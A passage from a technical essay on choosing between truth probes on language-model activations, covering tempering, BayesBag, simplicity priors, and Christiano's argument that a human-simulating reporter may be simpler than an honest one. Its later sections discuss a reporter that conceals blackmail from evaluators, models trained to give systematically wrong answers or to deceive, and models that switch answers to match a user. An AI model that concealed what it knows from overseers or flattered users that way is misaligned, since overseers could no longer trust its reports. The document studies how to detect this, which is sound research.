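Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary rule, and with η = 0 the labels have no effect. In one regression example, the best η was about 0.4. That value would reduce the odds between the two probes that scored 85 and 80 from 9⁵ to 9², or 81 to 1. The odds in the coin example would fall from a million to one to 256 to 1.

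Choosing η is difficult. Grünwald and van Ommen found that the obvious method, picking the value under which the weighted average best predicts each new data point from the earlier ones, tends to give an η close to 1, which doesn't solve the problem. Their SafeBayes method instead scores the predictions of a candidate drawn at random according to the current weights. This score can differ from the average's because an average of several wrong candidates can predict well when none of them does. In the coin example, an equal mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 gives a fair coin the correct probability of 0.5, but either hypothesis alone predicts it badly. If the weights keep passing through such mixtures, randomly drawn candidates predict much worse than the average, and SafeBayes lowers η.

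Grünwald and van Ommen tested Bayesian averaging on data in which half the points had no noise, while every candidate model assumed the same noise everywhere. Ordinary Bayesian averaging put its weight on needlessly complicated models, and over the first 100 points its squared error was about three times that of the best candidate. Unlike in the coin example, the weight did not go to the closest candidate. SafeBayes did far better on these data and was hardly worse than the ordinary method when the models were correct. They say further study is needed to find out whether such failures occur in real data.

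For a short list of fixed probes, tempering mainly delays the collapse. The evidence still grows in proportion to the number of labels, only more slowly. At η = 0.4, the two probes would again reach 59,049 to 1 after 250 labels if the gap in accuracy stayed the same.

Another option is to enlarge the list. The coin problem disappears if the hypotheses include every value from 0.2 to 0.8, because the weight can then gather around 0.5. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that, in general, the list has to contain every mixture of its members, which is rarely practical. In a blog post on overconfident model probabilities, Gelman (2024) writes that ordinary Bayesian methods usually work well for a continuous quantity, but that a list of separate models seems to be handled much better by methods such as stacking, which choose the weights for predictive accuracy. He calls explaining this difference within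 one theory an open problem, since any list can be turned into a continuum and vice versa. Adding mixtures would suit the layer-12 and layer-20 probes, but not B and H.

### Overconfidence in published research

Published work shows the same pattern as the artificial coin examples. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, reanalysed two well-known studies. One compared a standard model of the US economy with eight variants and gave a single variant a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues created 1,000 artificial data sets by resampling blocks of the original time series, and repeated the comparison on each. In 35% of them, one model received more than 0.99, but five different models did so across the data sets. The original economists don't seem to have trusted the result either, since they carried on with their basic model.

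The other study used brain scans to investigate where a speech signal enters a network of three brain regions. Its analysis gave one region a probability of 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, the analysis conclusively favored a different region in a noticeable share of the samples. Nobody knows the correct answer in either case, so the reanalyses show that the probabilities were unstable, not that the original results were wrong.

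To find the causes, they worked out how much the log odds between two linear regression models vary from one data set to the next. If both models assume the same, known amount of noise, the variance is

r × D + ½ × r² × F

D is the squared distance between the two models' best possible predictions, in units of the assumed noise variance. F measures the flexibility that the models don't share, and r is the true noise variance divided by the assumed one. The formula doesn't include how wrong the models are, though very wrong models can differ more from each other.

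Truth probes aren't regression models of this kind, but two of these causes readily apply to them too. The first is the choice of candidates. A developer who fears that most probes track the wrong thing has good reason to collect a few that are as different as possible. That makes D large, and Oelrich and colleagues warn that a small set of widely separated models is especially likely to produce overconfident weights. The second is a probe's confidence in its answers, which plays a role similar to r. At a confidence of 0.9, each disagreement changes the odds by a factor of 9. At 0.99, the factor is 99, and the five-answer margin would give odds of about 9.5 billion to 1.

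### Averaging over resampled labels

Resampling can also be part of the remedy. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, recommend computing the weights on many resampled data sets and averaging them, a method called BayesBag. With N labels, each resampled set consists of M labels drawn at random with replacement, so some labels appear several times and others not at all. About 100 such sets are usually enough. The weight of candidate k is

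(1/100) × Σ P(M_k | resampled labels)

If different resampled sets have different winners, the average splits the weight among those winners. For the probes that scored 85 and 80, with 15 disagreements and M = N = 100, the layer-12 probe would get a weight of about 0.90, or odds of about 9 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1. This is much closer to what the sign test suggests.

Huggins and Miller proved that when two distinct candidates are equally good, the ordinary weight of one of them goes to 0 or 1 with equal probability as the data grow. Bagging makes the weight less extreme, to a degree that depends on M. If M equals N, the bagged weight is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. If M grows more slowly than N but faster than √N, it converges to one half. They also considered a case in which the better candidate's expected lead is twice its standard deviation. The ordinary method then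 gives nearly all the weight to the worse candidate in about 1 data set in 50. The bagged method gives the worse candidate more than 90% of the weight in fewer than 7 data sets in 100,000.

The suggested default is M = N^0.95, which is about 79 for 100 labels, or N^0.75, about 32, if the candidates are clearly misspecified and there is enough data. With M = 32, the layer-12 probe's weight falls to roughly 0.76. The drawback is that when one candidate is right, the method needs somewhat more labels to identify it.

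BayesBag still collapses onto one probe when that probe is consistently better, because with enough labels the better probe gets nearly all the weight in every resampled set. This seems right if the goal is to predict labels, and it is an advantage over a fixed η, which slows both well-founded and accidental collapses.

Both the ordinary rule and the basic version of BayesBag treat the labels as independent, which frames from the same recording are not. A standard correction in survey statistics divides the number of labels by

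1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of labels per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 100 labels come from 20 recordings of the vault with five frames each, and ρ is 0.5, they count as about 33. Scaling the evidence down by the same factor gives odds of 9^(5/3), or about 39 to 1. This is tempering with η = 1/3, but with a reason for the value that developers can check. They can also resample whole recordings instead of single frames, much as Oelrich and colleagues resampled whole subjects and blocks of time. Huggins and Miller leave the theory for dependent data to future work.

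### Collapse from the prior

Now suppose that B and H give the same probability for each label. Every term in the sum is then log₂ 1, which is zero, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds however many labels there are.

If the prior odds are even, the weights stay even, so collapse requires a lopsided prior. A simplicity prior tends to be lopsided because probes take many bits to describe, and each extra bit halves a probe's prior weight. A linear probe with 4,096 weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes 65,536 bits. If a rival's description is one part in a thousand shorter, the difference is about 65 bits, and the odds in the rival's favour exceed 10¹⁹ to 1. Two probes can both keep a noticeable weight only if their description lengths differ by no more than a few bits. The size of the gap between B and H, and which of them it favours, depend on how one measures simplicity, but any sizeable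 gap settles the outcome before any labels are seen.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *On Bayesian Oracle Properties*, analyse this kind of tie in a general setting. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know the average of a quantity but can observe only a lower and an upper bound for each case. The lower bounds average −0.1, the upper bounds average 0.3, and the true average is 0.1. A model in which the average is exactly 0 fits perfectly, since 0 lies between the bounds. It is also simpler than a model that allows a range of values, so a strong enough penalty on complexity gives it all the weight even though it is wrong. Jiang and Li therefore advise against such a penalty when the data can't identify the answer. They also prefer averaging to selection in these cases, because averaging can keep every model that fits, including the true one that selection might discard.

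When B and H tie, averaging with an even prior keeps both, which is a point in favour of averaging that the coin examples obscure. The simplicity prior removes one of them.

The remedies for collapse caused by the labels don't help here. Every resampling of the labels gives the prior odds, so averaging the results does too. Huggins and Miller's result, that the weights can return to one half whatever the prior, doesn't apply because it requires the evidence to vary from label to label, and the evidence between B and H is always zero. Adjusting for correlation between labels makes no difference, since 100 labels and 33 labels both give zero evidence. SafeBayes can't detect a problem either, because if B and H are the only candidates, it gives every learning rate the same score and breaks the tie by picking the largest, which is 1.

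Tempering can even make this kind of collapse harder to undo. Under the ordinary rule, four trusted labels from tampered footage would overcome a 10-bit advantage for H. With η = 0.4, the same four labels provide only 5.1 bits, so H still leads by about 30 to 1, and the developers would need eight labels to overcome its advantage.

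## What makes one probe simpler than another?

In the vault example, the human simulator H was 10 bits simpler than the belief probe B by assumption. To measure such a gap, developers first have to choose a code, meaning a rule for writing any probe as a string of zeros and ones. If L(k) is the length of the string for candidate k, the simplicity prior is

P(M_k) ∝ 2^(−L(k))

In a prefix-free code, no string is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where a description ends. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the values 2^(−L) for such a code, where L is a description's length in bits, add up to at most 1, so they can serve as prior probabilities. Conversely, any prior defines a code in which candidate k takes about −log₂ P(M_k) bits.

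Labels have lengths too. A probe that gives the labels a probability of P(D | M_k) allows someone to write them down in −log₂ P(D | M_k) bits. The 20 vault labels take 20 bits without a probe, 15.7 bits with the surface-feature probe S, and 6.2 bits with B or H. The candidate with the highest posterior weight is the one with the smallest total:

L(k) + L(D | k)

This is the simplest version of the minimum description length principle, which Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* presents as a general method for choosing between explanations of data. Its weak point, which he also identifies, is that the first term can be large under one code and small under another, while probability theory fixes the second.

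### Length given the model

Because the developers already have the language model and every candidate reads the same one, the relevant length is conditional. It is the number of bits that specify the probe to someone who has the model. A description of B that started from nothing would also have to include the information the model contains about vaults, thieves and cameras. For a model with eight billion parameters of 16 bits each, that could take up to 128 billion bits. Up to a small correction, the model and the probe together take L(model) + L(probe | model) bits. The first term is the same for all candidates, so it cancels when the developers compare them.

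Conditioning on the model can make a probe's description much shorter, because the description can refer to parts of the model. Listing a linear probe's 4,096 weights takes 65,536 bits. A shorter description might be "at layer 12, use the output direction for the word 'true' minus the one for 'false'". Naming each word takes 17 bits if the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, and naming one of 32 layers takes 5, so this description takes 39 bits plus a fixed number of bits for the instructions.

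Probes with such short descriptions don't necessarily work. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) studied models that steer an agent through a grid of walls. They used a label-free tool that translates activations into the words the model is about to produce. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the direction word this tool rated highest matched the next move 27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A linear probe trained on activations from the same layer reached 80% accuracy.

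### Why counting parameters fails

All linear probes on a layer of 4,096 activations have 4,096 weights and one constant. A prior that depends only on the number of parameters gives them equal probability, so it can't favour either B or H.

Some measures depend on the values of the parameters. When a probe sorts text into several categories, its weights form a matrix. *Pareto Probing* (2020) measures the complexity of that matrix by its rank or its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) also uses the nuclear norm for linear probes, but uses the number of parameters for multilayer ones. If a truth probe outputs a single score, its matrix has only one row, so the rank is always 1 and the nuclear norm is the Euclidean length of the weight vector w.

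A flat charge of 16 bits per weight also makes every linear probe absurdly expensive. A probe saves at most one bit per true/false label, so one that costs 65,536 bits can't beat coin flips until there are more than 65,536 labels. A useful code has to charge some probes much less than others, and the available measures do this in different ways:

| Measure | What it rewards | Can it separate B and H on the same layer? |
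|---|---|---|
| Depth, width or number of parameters | A small network | No |
| Weight norm | Small weights | Yes |
| Sparsity | Few nonzero weights | Yes |
| Code length of the labels | Activations from which the labels are quick to learn | No |

Dimofte and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how complex a probe should be.

### Small weights, few weights, small networks

A Gaussian prior of width σ, the bell curve behind weight decay, gives a probe a length of

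constant + ‖w‖² / (2σ² ln 2) bits

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The constant is the same for all linear probes on a layer if their weights have the same precision. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, set σ to 10. At that width, a difference of 100 in ‖w‖² is worth only 0.7 bits. With σ = 1 it is worth 72 bits, or odds of about 5 × 10²¹ to 1.

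Small weights aren't necessarily simple. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out that 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but takes longer to write as a fraction, 1,117/50,000 instead of 1/10. They searched for small networks that predict strings from artificial languages, such as a run of a's followed by equally many b's. Penalizing squared weights produced a network that took 600 bits to describe and had a loss on new strings 11.4% above the theoretical optimum. Penalizing description length instead produced a network that took 139 bits and had a loss 0.1% above the optimum.

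Under a sparsity criterion, a probe is simpler if it uses fewer activations. Specifying 10 of 4,096 activations takes about 98 bits, and ten 16-bit weights take another 160, for a total of 258 bits, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit weight on every activation. Such probes may often be good enough. When Immer and colleagues allowed a separate penalty for each weight, their method effectively set many weights to zero. But the prior has to favour small sets of activations explicitly. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) gives every subset the same prior probability, so with 4,096 activations, specifying any subset takes 4,096 bits, regardless of its size. Sparsity also depends on the choice of axes, so a feature that lies along a single direction looks complicated if that direction mixes thousands of activations.

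Depth and width matter only when some candidates are nonlinear. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has about 410,000 parameters on the same layer, a hundred times as many as a linear probe. But the smallest network isn't always the best explanation of the labels. In most of the word-level tasks of Immer and colleagues, the marginal likelihood was highest for a probe with at least one hidden layer. Even linear probes overfitted there when the penalty on their weights was too weak. A prior could also penalise the computation a probe performs instead of its length.

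### The code length of the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid choosing a code for the weights by measuring how briefly someone can transmit the labels. The sender has the activations and the labels, and the receiver has only the activations. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, the sender uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything transmitted so far. The total is

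L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on the earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and K is the number of possible labels. The sender never transmits any weights. A probe that learns slowly still pays for its complexity, because it predicts the early blocks badly.

"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" tested the method on ELMo, an older language model, using two sets of labels. One set gave the real part of speech of each word, and the other gave each distinct word a random part of speech, which a probe could learn only by memorizing words. On the layer that represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Code length ranked the two more sensibly, at about 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones. A truth probe that had memorized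 which topics go with "true" should have a long code for the same reason.

If the sender averages over all possible weights at each step instead of training a single probe, the total code length in bits equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the marginal likelihood. Immer and colleagues, who use marginal likelihood to choose a probe's depth and weight penalty, therefore treat code length and marginal likelihood as equivalent measures. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) objects that a single number of this kind isn't enough to distinguish between competing explanations of why a probe does well on a given set of activations.

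Pimentel and Cotterell prefer to measure how hard the task is for a learner with limited data rather than how complex the probe is. Their Bayesian mutual information is the number of bits per label that the activations save for a learner who has already seen N labels. It can be negative, as it was when labels were scarce and probes on activations from BERT and similar models overfitted, predicting grammatical relations worse than label frequencies alone did. As labels accumulate, this measure settles at a finite value, while total code length keeps growing.

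These three methods are good for choosing a layer or a type of probe, but they can't be used to choose between B and H on the same layer, because they give a single score to all "linear probes on layer 12". If B and H read different layers, their scores may differ, but each score already includes the fit to the labels. Using it as a prior and then multiplying by the likelihood of the same labels would count the labels twice.

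### Changing the units of one activation

The weight norm can separate B and H, but which probe has the smaller norm depends on the units of the activations. Suppose a layer has only two activations, x₁ and x₂. On the labelled questions, x₁ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while x₂ is +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. B reads x₁ and H reads x₂. To output 0.9 or 0.1, a probe needs a total of +2.2 or −2.2 before the squeezing step, so B needs a weight of 2.2 and H needs a weight of 1.1.

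Now multiply x₁ by 4, and divide the weights with which the next layer reads it by 4. The language model computes the same function as before. B needs a quarter of its old weight and gives the same answers. With a Gaussian prior of width σ = 0.5, the prior odds are:

| | Weight of B | Weight of H | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1,400 to 1 for H |
| x₁ multiplied by 4 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 6 to 1 for B |

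*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) states that if any invertible matrix A changes the activations from h to Ah, the weights A^(−T)w produce the same scores as w did before, where A^(−T) is the inverse transpose of A. A penalty on squared weights breaks this equivalence. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that a network's input–output behaviour doesn't single out one natural way to measure lengths and angles in its activations.

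How freely the units can change depends on where the probe reads. In attention, a model compares tokens by multiplying lists of numbers called queries and keys. Yao and colleagues show that, in the standard form of attention, a matching change to the keys cancels any invertible change to the queries. Most truth probes read the main activations that pass from layer to layer. These changes don't affect those activations, so they give no reason to distrust lengths there.

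Even there, developers often rescale the activations. The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and deception, divide all activations in a layer by one number, their typical overall size. This doesn't change which of two probes has the smaller weights. But for regression with a penalty on squared weights, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes a different convention of standardizing each variable separately. In the two-activation example, that would make both x₁ and x₂ equal to +1 or −1, so B and H would tie. *Better prediction by use of co-data* (2014) reports that statisticians disagree about whether to standardize. In its comparison, the AUROC was 0.86 with standardization and 0.76 without.

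Whitening removes the correlations between activations as well as standardizing them. The squared norm of a probe's weights then equals the variance of its score, wᵀΣw, where w is the probe's weight vector and Σ the activations' covariance matrix, both in the original units. Two probes that give the same scores on the texts used for whitening therefore have equal norms. If a norm prior in the original units favours one of them, it is because that probe's feature accounts for more of the variation in the activations, so the prior partly measures salience. It also measures confidence, since a more confident probe along the same direction needs larger weights.

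Salience can differ greatly between features that a network computes equally well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two properties of its input, one easy and one hard. The network got both right on every test example, but the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. If each lay along a single direction, a probe for the hard property would need about ten times the squared norm to produce equally large scores. The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard property first, so the prior odds between two such probes would depend partly on the order in which the network learned the properties.

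### The choice of language

Measuring simplicity with a general-purpose programming language seems less arbitrary. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can compute this for every string. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. Grünwald explains that a string's complexities in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. *Meaningful Information* derives the constant from the length of the description needed to specify one language's machine to the other. Grünwald warns that the theorem gives little guidance for small samples, where the preferred hypothesis may depend on details of a language's syntax.

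The constant eventually stops mattering if each new label adds evidence for one probe over the other. The layer-12 probe gains about 0.16 bits per label over its layer-20 rival, so it would overcome a 30-bit handicap from an unfortunate choice of language after about 190 labels. B and H agree on all the available labels, so those labels can't help either one overcome such a handicap.

Suppose B takes 60 bits in one language and H takes 40. H is 20 bits shorter, so it is favored by about a million to one. If a second language can change each length by up to 30 bits, B might take 35 bits there and H 65. B would then be 30 bits shorter and favored by about a billion to one. The invariance theorem allows both results. Interpreters for practical languages usually take thousands of bits, so the theorem permits much larger reversals.

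Smaller choices about the code also affect the prior. The probe that refers to "true" and "false" took 39 bits because every word in the vocabulary took 17. Another reasonable code, with shorter names for common words, might use 8 bits for each of these two, which would reduce the total to 21. That would multiply the probe's prior weight by 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, relative to another probe whose description doesn't use those words.

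Developers can at least compute the lengths in several languages that they consider equally natural. If B is shorter in some and H in others, they have no good reason to move the prior odds far from even.

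## Does a simplicity prior favour what a human would believe over what the model believes?

Changing the code can reverse the ranking of two probes only if their lengths are fairly close. If there were a general reason for one candidate to be thousands of bits shorter, the choice of code would matter much less. Paul Christiano proposed such a reason in 2021, and it favours the human simulator H.

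His argument is about reporters like those in the vault story, which can do further reasoning of their own. The belief probe B is the linear counterpart of the honest reporter, called the direct translator.

### The argument in bits

In Christiano's example, a model watches several days of video and then answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People who have seen the later footage supply the training answers. Suppose the model foresees that someone will blackmail Alice without these people noticing. The direct translator would report the blackmail, and the human simulator would conceal it. Christiano expected the human simulator to have the shorter description, for these reasons:

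- Both reporters use the same model of the world, so the length of that model cancels.
- A good enough model of the world includes the people who write the labels, and predicts what they will write.
- The human simulator only has to specify where to find that prediction.
- The direct translator has to specify how the model's internal representations correspond to sentences. This takes many bits, because no short rule generates the meanings of all the words in a language.

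Christiano supposed that the world model takes a trillion bits, the human simulator another 1,000, and the direct translator another 10,000. With the world model included, the two totals differ by less than one part in 100 million. But a simplicity prior depends on the absolute difference of 9,000 bits, so the prior odds in favour of the human simulator are 2^9,000 to 1. If each trusted label from a separating question favoured the translator by 9 to 1, the developers would need about 2,840 such labels to make the odds even.

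Christiano made these figures up for illustration. Even a gap of ten bits would be hard to overcome, so which reporter is shorter matters more than the size of the gap.

### Where the human model comes from

The human simulator has a short description only if it can reuse an existing model of humans. Christiano (2021), in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, therefore worries most about systems whose main task already requires predicting people. Trading for profit, for example, probably requires this. A vault predictor trained only on footage of pedestals and burglars may have no representation of the evaluators. Even a system with a detailed model of people may not have computed how this evaluator would answer this question. The reporter would then have to do the remaining computation itself, and the instructions for that would add bits to its description.

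If there is no existing human model to reuse, the simulator has to include one. The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe does this, containing the evaluator's whole picture of the world and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. They point out that this seems to make the direct translator simpler, because the translator only has to map each human concept to something in the predictor, whereas the simulator has to include all the concepts and the relations between them.

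Christiano and colleagues then give a counterexample. The length of such a simulator depends only on the complexity of the human's picture of the world, but the length of the translator also grows with the complexity of the predictor's. If the predictor represents the vault as solid objects, a rule for counting the people in the room can be fairly short. The rule gets longer if the predictor represents molecules instead, and longer still for atoms and then fields. Eventually the translator becomes longer than the simulator, even if it only has to answer one narrow kind of question. They concede that this example is unrealistic and that the physical world is only finitely complex, but they consider other mismatches between human and machine concepts plausible.

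The two versions can therefore give opposite results for the same predictor. If a complete human model takes a million bits and the translation takes 10,000, a simulator that has to supply the human model is 990,000 bits longer than the translator, plus the length of its reasoning procedure. A simulator that can find the predicted answer in the world model with 1,000 bits is 9,000 bits shorter than the translator.

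### Does the world model already contain the translation?

The direct translator may also be able to reuse computation the model already does. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Hubinger, 2021) examines this possibility by writing both reporters as programs that differ only in the last step. Each program builds a world model from its input, deduces statements from that model, and passes them to a function that produces the answer. The honest function, f₊, translates the question into the system's internal language, finds the answer among the deduced statements, and translates it back into words. The mimicking function, f₋, looks for a deduced statement of the form "the human answers A to question Q" and outputs A. It can match Q as a string of characters without interpreting it.

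If both reporters fit all the labels, the odds in favour of the human simulator, in bits, are

L(f₊ | W) − L(f₋ | W)

where W is the world model and L(f | W) is the length of f for someone who already has W. For someone without W, f₊ would be much longer, because its description would have to include a whole language. But a world model that predicts what people say must contain a lot of information about language, and f₊ can refer to it. Hubinger thinks it very plausible that this supplies all the missing bits. Neither reporter would then have an advantage.

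This removes much of the presumption in favour of the human simulator, but it doesn't justify even odds, because nobody can estimate the overlap between a world model and a dictionary precisely enough to set the odds. If W supplied 99% of the missing 9,000 bits, the remaining 90 would still put the odds at about 10²⁷ to 1 for the simulator. If it supplied ten bits more than were missing, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 for the translator.

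Hubinger also gives two cases in which the translator can't reuse what it needs from the world model. In one, the world model simulates people neuron by neuron. Running the simulation produces the words they would say, so f₋ works. But there may be no part of the simulation from which f₊ could easily read off what those words mean, so f₊ has to include its own mapping from words to meanings.

In the other case, the world model includes an explicit account of how people understand language, including their mistakes, which an accurate model of people has to reproduce. The shortest f₊ uses this account unchanged. If people treat "the camera shows a diamond" as proof that the diamond is there, the supposedly honest reporter makes the same error and gives the same answers as the human simulator. Separating what the words mean from the mistakes people make with them takes extra bits, which count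 against the direct translator.

The first case seems remote for language models, which learn from text and not from neurons. The second is harder to dismiss because that text is full of human mistakes. Hubinger doesn't estimate how likely either case is. He assumes that an ordinary simplicity prior isn't good enough and examines alternatives, including Christiano's prior for models that have one output for the honest answer and another for the predicted human answer.

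### The case for honesty as the simpler rule

Many researchers have the opposite intuition, that "answer questions as well as you can" is a natural rule for a network to learn. Christiano reports that in seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, a large fraction of those optimistic about alignment expected smart enough models to generalize this way. But many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the entire project.

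One can defend the intuition by counting steps. To answer whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator looks up the diamond's location. The human simulator has to work out what the camera shows, what the evaluator notices, and what the evaluator concludes. A person would find the direct translator's rule easier to state and follow.

But a prior based on description length penalises the length of a rule's description, not the computation needed to follow it. A very short program can run a very long simulation. And if the world model has already worked out the evaluator's conclusion, the extra steps add no work for the human simulator. The intuition that these steps count against the human simulator is therefore strongest where the evaluator's answer isn't already available, which is where Christiano's argument is weakest anyway.

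Both sides rely on imagined systems, and neither offers a measured length for either reporter.

### From reporters to linear probes

A linear probe can't simulate a person or translate the language model's representations into human terms. To convert a representation of every position in a room into "inside the vault", a reporter has to search the positions for the diamond and then classify the one it finds, which a single weighted sum can't do in general. The 1,000 and 10,000 bits in Christiano's example are needed to specify abilities that neither linear candidate has. Each of B and H is therefore available only if the language model has already computed its answer in a form the probe can read.

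This leaves four possibilities:

| Does a linear feature for the model's own belief exist? | Does one for the human's belief exist? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | B and H are both available, and the prior decides between them |
| Yes | No | H is unavailable, however short a human simulator could be in principle |
| No | Yes | B is unavailable, and no prior can give it weight |
| No | No | Only probes for other features remain |

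The translation problem is also smaller for a truth probe than for the vault's reporter. A language model receives the statement in ordinary language and processes it before the probe reads the activations. The probe therefore only has to find the model's judgement of whether the statement is true, if there is one, without having to interpret words such as "diamond" itself.

If both features exist, each probe is a short pointer to a direction. A code that lists every weight gives both probes the same length, so the prior favours neither. A code that can refer to parts of the model, like the one that described a probe in 39 bits, may favour B. A model represents one actual vault but may represent the beliefs of many people, so a human simulator might need one more word to specify whose belief it reads. That word would add 17 bits and put the odds at 131,072 to 1 in favour of B. The advantage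 could disappear or reverse if training made one evaluator's judgment the model's default.

Some evidence suggests that models default to reality. When Steele and colleagues followed their text about Anna's cup with just "The cup is", models completed it with the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases. Small models may also lack the human-belief feature. Given text that specified only which of two painters a character had seen, three models with 7 billion parameters reliably inferred the character's belief, but three with 3 billion did not.

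A model can also have an unreliable human-belief feature. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment on two 7-billion-parameter models in which the representation of reality was fairly stable, but the representation of a character's belief changed with irrelevant details of the wording. A probe on such a feature would get some questions wrong even when the human was right, so ordinary labels would count against it.

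Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, give a reason why the layer might matter. They studied false-belief questions, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some heads in the model's middle layers track whether a representation diverges from the current state of the world. A separate group in later layers retrieves the answer, and the two groups jointly determine the output.

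Suppose a middle layer holds the truth about a yes/no question and a separate flag for whether the human is mistaken. The human's answer is the truth when the flag is off and the opposite when it is on. No weighted sum of the two can compute this, so that layer would have no linear human simulator. A probe fitted to questions where the human is always right would read the truth. In later layers, the model might already have combined the two into the human's answer, and a linear probe could then read either the truth or that answer. Sahin and colleagues did not test truth probes in this way, but an earlier experiment found a difference between layers in the same direction.

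### Probes on "quirky" models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, deliberately created a tie between two candidates. They trained language models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake if it contained "Bob". In one of the 12 datasets, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset, producing 96 quirky models.

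They then fitted linear probes to Alice's prompts. On these, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the labels can't show which of the two a probe is reading. The two differ on Bob's prompts when the question is one where Alice and Bob disagree. On those prompts, a probe that reads the correct answer has an AUROC of 1, and a probe that reads the model's output has an AUROC of 0.

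In the middle layers, the probes usually read the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. The best method then recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against an untruthful floor of 0.53 and a truthful ceiling of 0.87.

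In later layers, probes sometimes track the model's output instead of what it believes. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer that achieves at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. This rule acts as a prior because it chooses between probes that do almost equally well on Alice's questions. But it isn't a simplicity prior, since naming an early layer takes as many bits as naming a late one.

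The model seems to have represented both the correct answer and Bob's wrong one, whether the prompt named Alice or Bob. When Mallen and colleagues took probes fitted to Bob's wrong answers on Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's prompts, the probes did not switch to the model's output. So the tie in the middle layers wasn't resolved in favour of the correct answer merely because the model represented no alternative.

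The alternative to the model's belief here was the model's own output, not an evaluator's belief. The output and the evaluator's belief would match in a model that tells evaluators what they already think, so the late-layer result is a reason for caution about such models. Jayabahu has since found a similar failure at the final layer of several models trained or told to deceive a rival.

### Truth against a persona's beliefs

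A probe for what is true and a probe for what the model takes to be true can also fit ordinary true/false labels equally well. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on external collections of true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The probes seemed to follow the models' judgments about the world, even when these differed from the correct answer, and the probes' scores helped predict whether a model would retract an answer. This favours B over a probe for truth itself, as one would expect if a model can represent only its own estimate of the truth.

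In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether truth probes track the beliefs of a character the model is playing. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical personas, such as Darwin, who would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. After they fine-tuned it on 300 question-and-answer pairs per persona, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time. They used the probes to score statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, so the truth probes had not become probes for what the character believes.

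However, the probes still responded to plausibility. After the fine-tuning, false statements that the character would have believed scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were accepted in the character's time and are still true. Since the fine-tuning added so little, most of that 0.43 must come from something other than the role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that these falsehoods sound plausible and that their probes may partly track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

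Sturgeon and colleagues also fitted a probe to distinguish false statements the character would have believed from false ones it would have rejected. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. This shows less than it seems to, because two random directions in the model's 8,192-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.01 in size.

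The scores of two probes can still be related when the probes are at right angles. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found on the same model that the ordinary cosine between two probes explained only 56% of the variation in AUROC when one probe was tested on the other's data. A version that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more explained 98%.

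### Truth against what a user believes

A user who states an opinion resembles the human evaluator in the vault story more than Darwin does. Ying and colleagues recorded Llama 3.3 70B's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked the questions again with an introduction in which the user claimed expertise and named an answer. They paired cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where it kept its original one.

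A probe that read the original belief should have scored the switched answers as less true. But probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, appears to be part of the cause. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements, its AUROC on this test was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the assistant.

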